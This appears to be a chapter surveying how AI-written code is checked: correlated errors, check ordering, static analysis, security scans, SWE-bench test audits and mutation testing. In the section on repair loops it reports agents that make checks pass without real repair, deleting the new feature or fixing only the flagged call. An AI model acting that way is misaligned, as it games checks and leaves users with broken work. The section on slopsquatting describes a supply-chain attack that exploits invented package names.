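In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each answer. Some engineers also proposed running two versions on large numbers of test inputs and assuming the output was right whenever the two outputs matched, which would have provided a test oracle with little effort. Both ideas depend on separate teams making different mistakes.

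Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. All worked from one specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and they were not allowed to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

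Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if failures had been independent (calculated from the test statistic in the paper). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when precision is limited.

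About half the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest several possible reasons, including that compilers and tests may be better at catching one person's slip than a misconception many people share. If so, the errors that reach a ladder's upper layers are the ones another author or reviewer is most likely to miss as well. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The experiment also covered only one application, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method objected strongly, and the pair responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accuses some of those supporters of misstating the work.

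Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. 48 of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents mistakenly calculated the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of failing versions written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

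Voting still helped. Single versions failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three, deciding by majority, failed on an average of 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that voting is useful. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one very poor version accounted for more than half of all the single-version failures, and two sound versions can easily outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three versions share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

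Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on a wider range of tasks, using twelve models, 224 programming problems and five languages. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where checking against a second program would be most valuable. Most of the models were small or old, so the exact percentages may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

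### Language models as reviewers

Language models also tend to agree on wrong answers when they judge work instead of producing it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. When some models marked the answers of others, they tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

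A large panel of reviewers can therefore contain few independent opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models that labelled texts. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. These models were labelling texts, not finding bugs, so the correlation between code reviewers could be higher or lower.

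*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to code review. It distinguishes several ways a reviewer can be independent: starting without the conversation that produced the work, having no memory of earlier reviews, having no reason to defer to the author, or being a different model. The experiment used 30 pieces of work, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%.

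GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone. The two models did find partly different errors, so the result could also be explained by each model catching errors the other tended to miss. A second review by a cheaper model from another company was no better than a second review by the original model. The same-model results are less certain because Song's records of those sessions do not include the raw output. He excluded one run because he could not confirm that the model's findings were unedited.

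### Which check should run first?

Many teams stop at the first failed check, since a program that fails the type check has to change whatever the test results are. If a program must pass every check to be accepted, the order of the checks affects the average work needed to check a program, but not which programs are accepted.

Suppose check A costs c_A and rejects a program with probability r_A, while check B costs c_B and rejects with probability r_B, independently of A. The check that runs first always costs its full amount, and the other runs only if the program passes. The expected costs are:

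- A first: c_A + (1 − r_A) × c_B
- B first: c_B + (1 − r_B) × c_A

Cancelling the terms that appear in both shows that A should go first if r_A × c_B is greater than r_B × c_A. Dividing both sides by r_A × r_B turns this into a simple comparison:

c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B

So the check with the lowest cost per rejection should go first. The rule extends to longer ladders because swapping two neighbouring checks does not change the expected cost of the others. Swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order lowers the total, and repeating this puts all the checks in order of rising cost per rejection. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits this result to Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969), who each worked in a different context.

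Suppose a type check takes 10 seconds and rejects 10% of programs, while a test suite takes 600 seconds and rejects 40%. The type check takes 10 / 0.1 = 100 seconds per rejection, and the tests take 600 / 0.4 = 1,500. Running the type check first takes 10 + 0.9 × 600 = 550 seconds on average, while running the tests first takes 600 + 0.6 × 10 = 606. The type check would be worth running even if the tests caught every type error, because the tests alone would take 600 seconds rather than 550.

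The quickest check does not always belong at the start. A 5-second check that rejects only one program in 1,000 takes 5,000 seconds per rejection, so it should run after the tests. This is consistent with Vary's advice to use the quickest command that is also informative. The best order also depends on how a team values people's time. If a developer can skim a patch in two minutes and rejects 20% of patches, each rejection takes 600 seconds, and the developer should look before the tests run. If the team values a minute of the developer's time as much as ten minutes of computer time, each rejection is equivalent to 6,000 seconds of computer time, and the tests should run first.

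Some orders are impossible because a program in a compiled language has to build before its tests can run. The rule also assumes, as the formal version in *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) does, that each check has a known chance of passing that is independent of the other checks. If the tests catch most type errors, a type check run after them rejects few programs. A team should then compare the expected costs of whole sequences, using each check's pass rate among the programs that reach it.

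The simple rule ignores the fact that a coding agent usually repairs a rejected program and tries again. Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar's *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* studies a factory version of the problem that allows for rework. For agents, Vary argues that running the full test suite on structurally broken code produces a mass of confusing failures, which the agent then tries to fix all at once. But stopping at the first failure can hide a second, unrelated mistake. Suppose a Python program has one type error and one logic error, and the agent fixes each at the first attempt. Running the type check before the tests takes three rounds and 1,230 seconds of checking. Running both at the same time reveals both errors in the first round, so checking takes two rounds and 1,200 seconds.

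## What do compilers, type checkers and static analysis catch?

Static analysis examines a program without running it, which is why a type check is quick. Compilers, security scanners and linters (which look for likely mistakes and poor style) also work this way. Static tools can find faults in code that no test reaches, but they only report kinds of fault that somebody has written a rule for, and few of those rules concern what the requester wanted.

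### What each tool examines

| What the tool examines | An error it should report | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | No colon after `if total > 100` | `total` compared with the text `"100"` |
| Names and imports | `totl` written for `total` | An import of a real package that does the wrong job |
| Types | `total` compared with the text `"100"` | `>=` written for `>` |
| Data flow | Text from a web form that reaches a database command unchecked | A discount taken before returns |
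| Known dangerous patterns | A call to a broken encryption method | A page with no permission check |

Grammar and types have exact rules, so a sound checker reports every violation, although in Python it can check little in code without type annotations. Data-flow analysis is less certain. A typical target is Khachaturov's database function, which puts a user's identifier straight into a command. An analysis tool labels the identifier as untrusted where it enters the program, follows it through assignments and function calls, and raises an alert if it reaches the command unchecked. The tool relies on lists of entry points and dangerous operations. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) note in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that such fixed lists cause both missed flaws and false alarms.

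Pattern matching is simpler still. A scanner such as Bandit flags Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, even if no attacker could control that text.

### How often does AI-written code fail to compile?

The *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) from Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, reports that the share of test functions with valid syntax rose from about 50% in 2023 to 95%. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), published a few months later, reports 99.9%.

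Those tests ask a model to fill in part of one function. Changes to large projects in stricter languages still fail to compile more often. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1) tried to repair planted defects in open-source projects without access to a compiler. Of 851 apparent repairs, 50 did not compile: 34 of the 263 in Rust and 16 of the 305 in C++. Every repair in Java, TypeScript and Python compiled, though for Python this meant only that the code parsed and used no undefined names.

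### Blocking type errors while the model writes

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. On average, 94% of the compile errors in the models' code were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

Their method prevents type errors during generation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and drawing one. A filter then checks whether the program so far, with that token added, could still become a well-typed program. If it couldn't, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model draws again. An ordinary type checker can't do this because it rejects any half-written program.

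In one example, the partial program ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but leaves an argument of the wrong type. The filter searches for operations that turn a number into text and blocks any continuation that can't lead to one. With the filter on, the model instead wrote `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

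When the models wrote functions from a description, the filter removed more than half of the compile errors, while a perfect grammar filter would have removed less than a tenth. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% on average, because most failing programs already compiled. For example, Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, wrote 636 programs for one benchmark. About 130 failed, but only 17 of those had compile errors. With the filter, only 2 had compile errors, but about 116 still failed.

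The filter helped most in repairing programs that did not compile, raising the share that passed the tests by a relative 37%. It also increased the typical time to write a function by 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other. It supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept any program that compiled without the filter and used it only to retry the rest. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how to state what a program should do, considers such filters viable for many syntactic problems but doubts that anyone yet knows how well they will work at scale. Models that rarely make compile errors also benefit less from these filters.

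### Packages that do not exist

Most programs import packages, which are reusable code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.2% of the package names in code from commercial models of 2024 did not exist, and 21.7% of those from open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Their rates were between 3.6% and 5.0%, so the open model now did about as well as the commercial ones, but the lowest rate was no lower than the lowest in 2024.

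Looking up the name in the registry catches this mistake, but only until somebody registers the name. In an attack called slopsquatting, the attacker publishes malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. The installation then succeeds, so the developer sees no error. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Such attacks seem to be rare so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

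A name can also exist and still be wrong. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested locally run models, and half the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI as poor lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `faiss`. The real library of that name is correctly imported with `import faiss`, but developers usually install it as `faiss-cpu`, so the same word can be right in the program and wrong in the install command. Churilov's earlier figures were about a fifth too high for each model, mainly because they included correct imports of this kind as invented names.

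The models Churilov tested could not look anything up. An agent that runs the install command will learn if a package is missing, but a successful installation doesn't show that the package is the right one.

### Security scans

Security has not improved along with syntax. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average security pass rate of 56%, up from 55% in the first report a year earlier. The best of the new models, GPT-5.5, scored 68%.

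Each of the 80 tasks in Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) is a function with a piece missing and a comment describing what the missing code should do. Five tasks cover each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four security flaws, and the model can complete each task securely or insecurely. The prompt does not mention security. Veracode compiles the result where necessary and runs its own scanner on it.

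| Flaw | What goes wrong | Pass rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program uses a broken or risky method | 87% |
| SQL injection | A user's text can change a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's text can run as code in a web page | 15% |
| Log injection | A user's text can forge entries in a log | 12% |

Veracode attributes the divide to what the model can know. For the first two flaws, one way of writing the code is always safe, but for the other two the model has to know which variables contain text from users, and a single function often doesn't show this. An agent could search the rest of the project for that information, but the tests in Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) used raw models, not agents.

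The differences between types of flaw are more informative than the overall figure. Every task was an opportunity to introduce a flaw, and much ordinary code offers none, so the results do not mean that 44% of all AI-written code is insecure. The four rates in the table average 49%, so the 56% must come from a different grouping or weighting. The company also has a commercial interest in low scores.

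Veracode chose flaws that its scanner finds reliably, whereas Lunghi and colleagues studied flaws that are harder for scanners to detect. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with separate security tests, between 62% and 87% of the working programs from three models failed at least one security test. Two free scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, flagged only 4% to 6% of those insecure programs. A scanner that follows data between functions might find more, but no scanner can use pattern matching to find code that is missing, such as an omitted permission check.

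On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because they trigger scanner alerts, the same tools flagged at least 80% of the insecure programs. But between 39% and 52% of their alerts on working programs were false alarms. These percentages are rough because a language model labelled which programs were secure. Two human experts who labelled a sample of 50 agreed with each other on only 33.

### Repairing the code until the tool is silent

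A compiler error shows an agent where the problem is and usually what kind it is. *LLMLOOP* (2026) describes a system that sends compile errors back to the model until the code compiles or the system reaches a limit, then does the same with failed tests and static analysis warnings. The agent in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) gets this feedback after each edit.

Wynter measured how much such messages help. The 25 defective pull requests contained 31 planted defects, most of which broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on importing web code into the part that handles data. The agents tried to repair the defects either alone or with findings from a checker called CodeAssure, and a repair counted only if the code compiled and kept its new feature.

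| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, which detected all 31 defects. Nine free tools in their standard configurations together detected 8. The experiment is good evidence that agents can use accurate findings, but it does not show how often a checker will produce them.

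Agents also sometimes cleared a defect without repairing it. Working alone, Fable removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. With CodeAssure's findings, it did so in 17 runs, and in none after Wynter turned on a check for deleted files. In another case, a change had broken four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. Haiku fixed all four in each of its five runs alone, but in four of its five runs with the checker, it fixed only the reported call.

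Even genuine fixes can make a clean result less informative. Suppose 100 programs were written carefully, and 90% of them have no warnings and 10% have a logic error. Another 100 were written carelessly, and 30% of them have no warnings and 50% have a logic error. If warnings and logic errors are unrelated within each group, 120 programs have no warnings, and 24 of those (20%) contain a logic error, compared with 30% of all 200 programs. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a program is free of logic errors. Now suppose an agent fixes every warning but none of the logic errors. All 200 programs now have no warnings, and 30% of them still contain a logic error. The code has improved, but a clean result no longer helps anyone identify the programs that are less likely to have a logic error.

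Lunghi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fed scanner alerts to models. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose significantly in only two. With one method, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash went from 10% to 57% on the first measure and from 52.5% to 64.4% on the second. Judging the method by the same scanner that guided it would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

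### Stricter types, custom rules and false alarms

A team can catch more errors with these tools by giving them more to check. If the shop's code has separate types for dollars and cents, a type checker will reject a call that passes cents to a function expecting dollars. *The Specification Spectrum* describes stronger type systems in which a type can include a condition, such as a number being greater than zero. Code that breaks the condition does not compile, but someone still has to choose the right condition.

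Custom lint rules can similarly check a project's structure. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes one developer's experience with a single application. The developer restricted which folders could import from which, and expanded the error messages to explain the intended layers. The agent broke the rules a handful of times, then used the messages to correct itself. Limits on file and function length also led to useful restructuring, but in the web interface they produced long chains of small components that passed ever more values to one another. The developer worried that too many warnings could push an agent into needless rewrites.

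False alarms do more harm when an agent reads them, because it may act on warnings that a person would ignore. BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, requires the server to accept connections from other machines, but a Semgrep rule warns against that setting. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to put the task first if it conflicted with a warning. The models still removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the applications unreachable. For DeepSeek, the share of working applications fell from 65.9% to 48.0%.

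Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that contradict the task before the agent receives them. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes another approach, in which the error message allows the agent to suppress a warning if it writes down a reason. The agent sometimes made exceptions too readily. It often raised the limit on function complexity, although it could suggest good simplifications when the developer pressed it. But the exceptions were visible in the code, and the developer found them a good place to start a review.

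## How often do wrong programs pass tests that others wrote?

A static tool has no rule about discounts, but a test can contain one. A test written by someone other than the agent is also less likely to reflect the agent's misreadings. Benchmarks for coding agents rely on such tests. Many agents have attempted the same tasks, so researchers can strengthen the tests and count how many accepted solutions then fail. On SWE-bench Verified, the most closely audited of these benchmarks, two audits estimated that about 11% and 20% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The tests also rejected many correct solutions.

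### How SWE-bench scores a patch

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers resolved with a pull request. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the pull request, and writes its own patch. The benchmark scores the patch with hidden tests, which the agent can't read.

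OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests, and a patch has to pass every test in both. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the developers' repair and pass after it, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before and after the repair, so they check whether a patch has broken something else. If the issue were that orders of exactly $100 get the discount by mistake, a FAIL_TO_PASS test would check that a $100 order costs $100, and the earlier tests at $50 and $150 would be PASS_TO_PASS.

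OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified after 93 developers had screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. The developers rated how clear each issue was and whether the tests might reject a valid solution. They could mention in a free-text field that the tests might accept a wrong solution, but they did not rate this, so it is not surprising that weak tests remained in the set.

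### Strengthening the tests and scoring again

Researchers had already found this problem in simpler benchmarks. In 2023, EvalPlus added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a set of short Python functions. It made some of them by altering existing inputs, for example by repeating an item in a list. According to Amrollahi and colleagues, roughly a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed the expanded set.

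In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in SWE-bench by reading patches instead of adding tests. Three of them compared 251 passing patches from a GPT-4 agent with the developers' patches. They judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete, and another 9 changed different files or functions from the developers' patches. They attributed these 78 passes (31%) to weak tests.

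Their headline result, a fall in the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, also comes from removing 82 patches for issues whose text or comments gave away the solution, and 35 whose logs did not confirm that every test had passed. Removing only the 78 would lower the score from 10.9% to 7.5%. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, object to treating suggested solutions as a flaw, because real bug reports often contain them.

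Reading patches is also an unreliable way to find errors. *SWE-Bench+* gives, as one example of an incorrect patch, a change to a Django class that stores a set of items as the keys of a dictionary. The developers made the class reversible by reversing the dictionary, while the agent reversed the dictionary's keys. The two patches as described do the same thing, because reversing a dictionary in Python means going through its keys in reverse order, but Aleithan and colleagues write that the outputs are entirely different.

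Running the patches on new inputs gives firmer evidence. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on the developers' and the agents' patches, and reviewed any differences by hand. One task was to make the plotting library Seaborn handle missing data when it fits a curve to x and y values. An agent's patch passed the original test, which had values missing from both x and y, but stopped with an error on a new test that had values missing only from x.

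*UTBoost* found such weaknesses in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Of the 584 accepted agent patches for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. The scoring software also misread test results that ran over two lines of a log, and correcting this brought the total to 169 wrong patches. The leading agent's score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%. Amrollahi and colleagues report that *UTBoost* found scores inflated by 6 to 7 points, but the tables in *UTBoost* show about one point for most of the leading agents.

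*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), which studied three agents, reports a figure of about 6 points. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something tested in another file. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

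PatchDiff is a tool that gives a language model the developers' patch and the agent's patch and asks for a test that only one of them passes. It found that 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' patches. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch stopped these errors by skipping the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

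A patch can differ from the developers' patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches and found that 28.6% were certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that 11% of all accepted patches are wrong.

The largest audit is *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead author with *UTBoost*. It added tests to half of the Verified tasks and rescored 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 leading submissions. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

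| Audit | What it did | Accepted patches it found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | Compared patches by eye | 78 of 251 (31%) |
| *UTBoost* | Added tests by GPT-4o | 92 of 584 on 26 weak tasks (15.7%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Ran all existing tests, then searched for differences | About 11%, partly extrapolated |
| *SWE-ABS* | Added tests aimed at unchecked code and plausible mistakes | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) |

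The audits cover different agents and count different things, so their percentages do not show a trend. The 11% includes only patches that Wang and colleagues were certain were wrong, while the 19.8% is accurate only if every added test is fair. One example in *SWE-ABS* shows how hard fairness is to judge. An issue asked Django to pass a database password through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developers converted the password to text, but 25 accepted patches did not, so those patches fail if the password is a number. This is a plausible bug, but the issue as *SWE-ABS* summarises it does not mention numeric passwords.

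*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, points out that the *SWE-ABS* team had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks before the main evaluation because they required behaviour specific to the developers' patch. Any such tests the team missed would make the 19.8% too high.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Developers usually write the tests in a pull request to check one existing repair, so the tests can require details that nobody could infer from the issue. In one task from the original SWE-bench, the issue is that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request.

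In 2024, OpenAI flagged 61.1% of the tasks it screened because their tests might reject valid solutions. An objection from one of three annotators was enough to flag a task, and OpenAI accepted that this probably removed some sound tasks. But *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported that many unfair tests remained.

For that audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

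- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required one particular implementation. For example, a task for the code checker Pylint asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch without a function of that name fails before any test runs.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for something the issue did not request. One SymPy pull request resolved three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
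- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training (contamination). GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly require, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it in about version 4.1. A model may therefore pass an unfair test because it has memorised the developers' repair, so a task can be unfair even if agents solve it.

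### Why the estimates of flawed tasks differ

Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, still gives this estimate, although it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* put the share of tasks with unfair tests at 23%.

| Audit | Tasks examined | Flawed | Share of all 500 |
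|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 that five leading submissions all failed | 14 | 5–10%, extrapolated |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 that o3 did not consistently solve | About 82 | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | 117 | 23% |

Much of the gap between 5–10% and 59.4% arises because the percentages describe different things. OpenAI's figure is the share of flawed tasks among the hard tasks it audited. Those 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

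But the reviewers also disagreed about the hard tasks themselves. Brand and Denain rejected 35% of those they inspected. At that rate, they would have rejected about 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks, compared with OpenAI's count of 82. Brand and Denain thought they were being strict, and had marked down a task because its issue mentioned only negative hours while its test included negative minutes. OpenAI probably found more problems partly because it used at least six reviewers per task and sent any problem that one of them raised to another team, which gave it more chances to notice a hidden requirement. Brand and Denain also extrapolated only to tasks that at most two of the five submissions had solved, so they did not count unfair tests that most agents pass.

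Aggarwal and Hu count unfair tasks, whose tests would reject some reasonable repairs by a competent developer who had read only the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged each task from the issue and the tests, and a task counted as unfair only if both models flagged it. On tasks with known answers, the pair flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones, but these were clear cases and the models may do worse on borderline ones. The 30 leading submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

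That gap could exist because the tests are unfair or because the flagged tasks are harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests wherever they required something the issue didn't specify. The unrepaired code still had to fail the loosened tests, and the developers' repair had to pass them. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

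Any weaker test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected had missed a case related to the issue. Some of the 61% probably have similar faults, so that figure is an upper bound. For example, one loosened test for Pylint would accept any absolute file path containing the program's name, including wrong ones.

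If all these patches were correct, the typical leading submission would gain 45 tasks. *SWE-ABS* removed an average of 73 tasks from each of its 30 submissions. The two sets of submissions may differ, and both figures may be too high, but they suggest that false acceptance and false rejection partly cancel out in a benchmark score. A developer deciding whether to accept a single patch still faces the full risk of either error.

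### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger tasks in several programming languages. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit of the 731 public tasks. Agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while engineers working in parallel found 249 (34.1%). They disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they could have missed other broken tasks.

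*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and removed 89. The total, 66%, is much higher than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but it includes tasks with problems other than unfair tests. In 247 of the repaired or removed tasks, the main problem was the grading set-up. For example, some scripts ran every test in a project, so an unrelated failure could count against a correct patch. Another 156 tasks (21% of the benchmark) had tests that required something the instructions left out or even contradicted.

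Only 34 had insufficient tests as their main problem. In one, the agent had to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

Dan and colleagues usually repaired an unfair task by adding the missing requirement to its instructions. After engineers corrected a task's instructions in response to an audit flag, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' patch had to solve it from the new instructions and pass the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain. With a score that high, few of the tests can be rejecting correct work, but it is weak evidence of how much wrong work they accept, because lenient tests would also produce a high score.

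### Running a line without checking it

These audits needed many people or many rival patches. An ordinary team has neither, so it needs another way to judge its tests. The most common measure is coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Here is a test for the correct discount function, with `>`:

```python
def test_amount_due():
    amount_due(50)
    amount_due(150)
```

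The $150 order runs the line that applies the discount, and the $50 order runs the line that returns the full price. Every line runs, so coverage is 100%. But the test never compares a result with an expected value, so it can fail only if the function crashes. It would pass even if the function charged nothing for every order.

Low coverage is still useful to know about, because tests can't find a fault in a line they never run. *SWE-ABS* first looked for lines that each repair affected but no test ran, and had a language model write tests for them. It then needed another method to find faults in lines that the tests ran but did not properly check.

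### Planting faults to test the tests

That method was mutation testing, the technique behind `vary mutate`. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small fault planted in it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail (*Test vs Mutant*, 2026). If a mutant passes every test, the team has found a fault that its tests would miss.

The table below shows five mutants of the discount function. The first set of tests is the one without expected values. The second has the correct prices for orders of $50 and $150, the third adds an order of $100, and the fourth also adds one of $101.

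| Planted fault | No expected values | $50 and $150 | With $100 | With $101 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `0.9` becomes `1.9` | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The last line returns 0 | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| `100` becomes `101` | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
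| Mutation score | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

Coverage is 100% in all four columns. The mutation score separates them, and the survivors indicate which orders to test next.

Mutation testing can take a lot of computing time. If a project has 1,000 mutants and its tests take ten minutes, running all the tests on every mutant takes almost seven days on one machine. A team can reduce this by running only the tests that reach the altered line. People also have to examine the mutants that pass every test. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) argues that this effort often outweighs the savings from generating mutants with fixed rules. It found that a language model given the existing tests can produce fewer but more useful mutants.

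Some survivors do not reveal a weakness in the tests. Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers by checking `if a > b`. Changing `>` to `>=` makes no difference, because when the numbers are equal, either one is the right answer. This is an equivalent mutant, and no test can catch it, although the same change to the discount function is a real fault. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes that no algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, and that any left in the count keep the score below 100%, which can make developers doubt a good set of tests. It also cites industry reports that equivalent mutants are not the main obstacle to adoption. Other obstacles include the computing power required and the difficulty of fitting the method into developers' routines.

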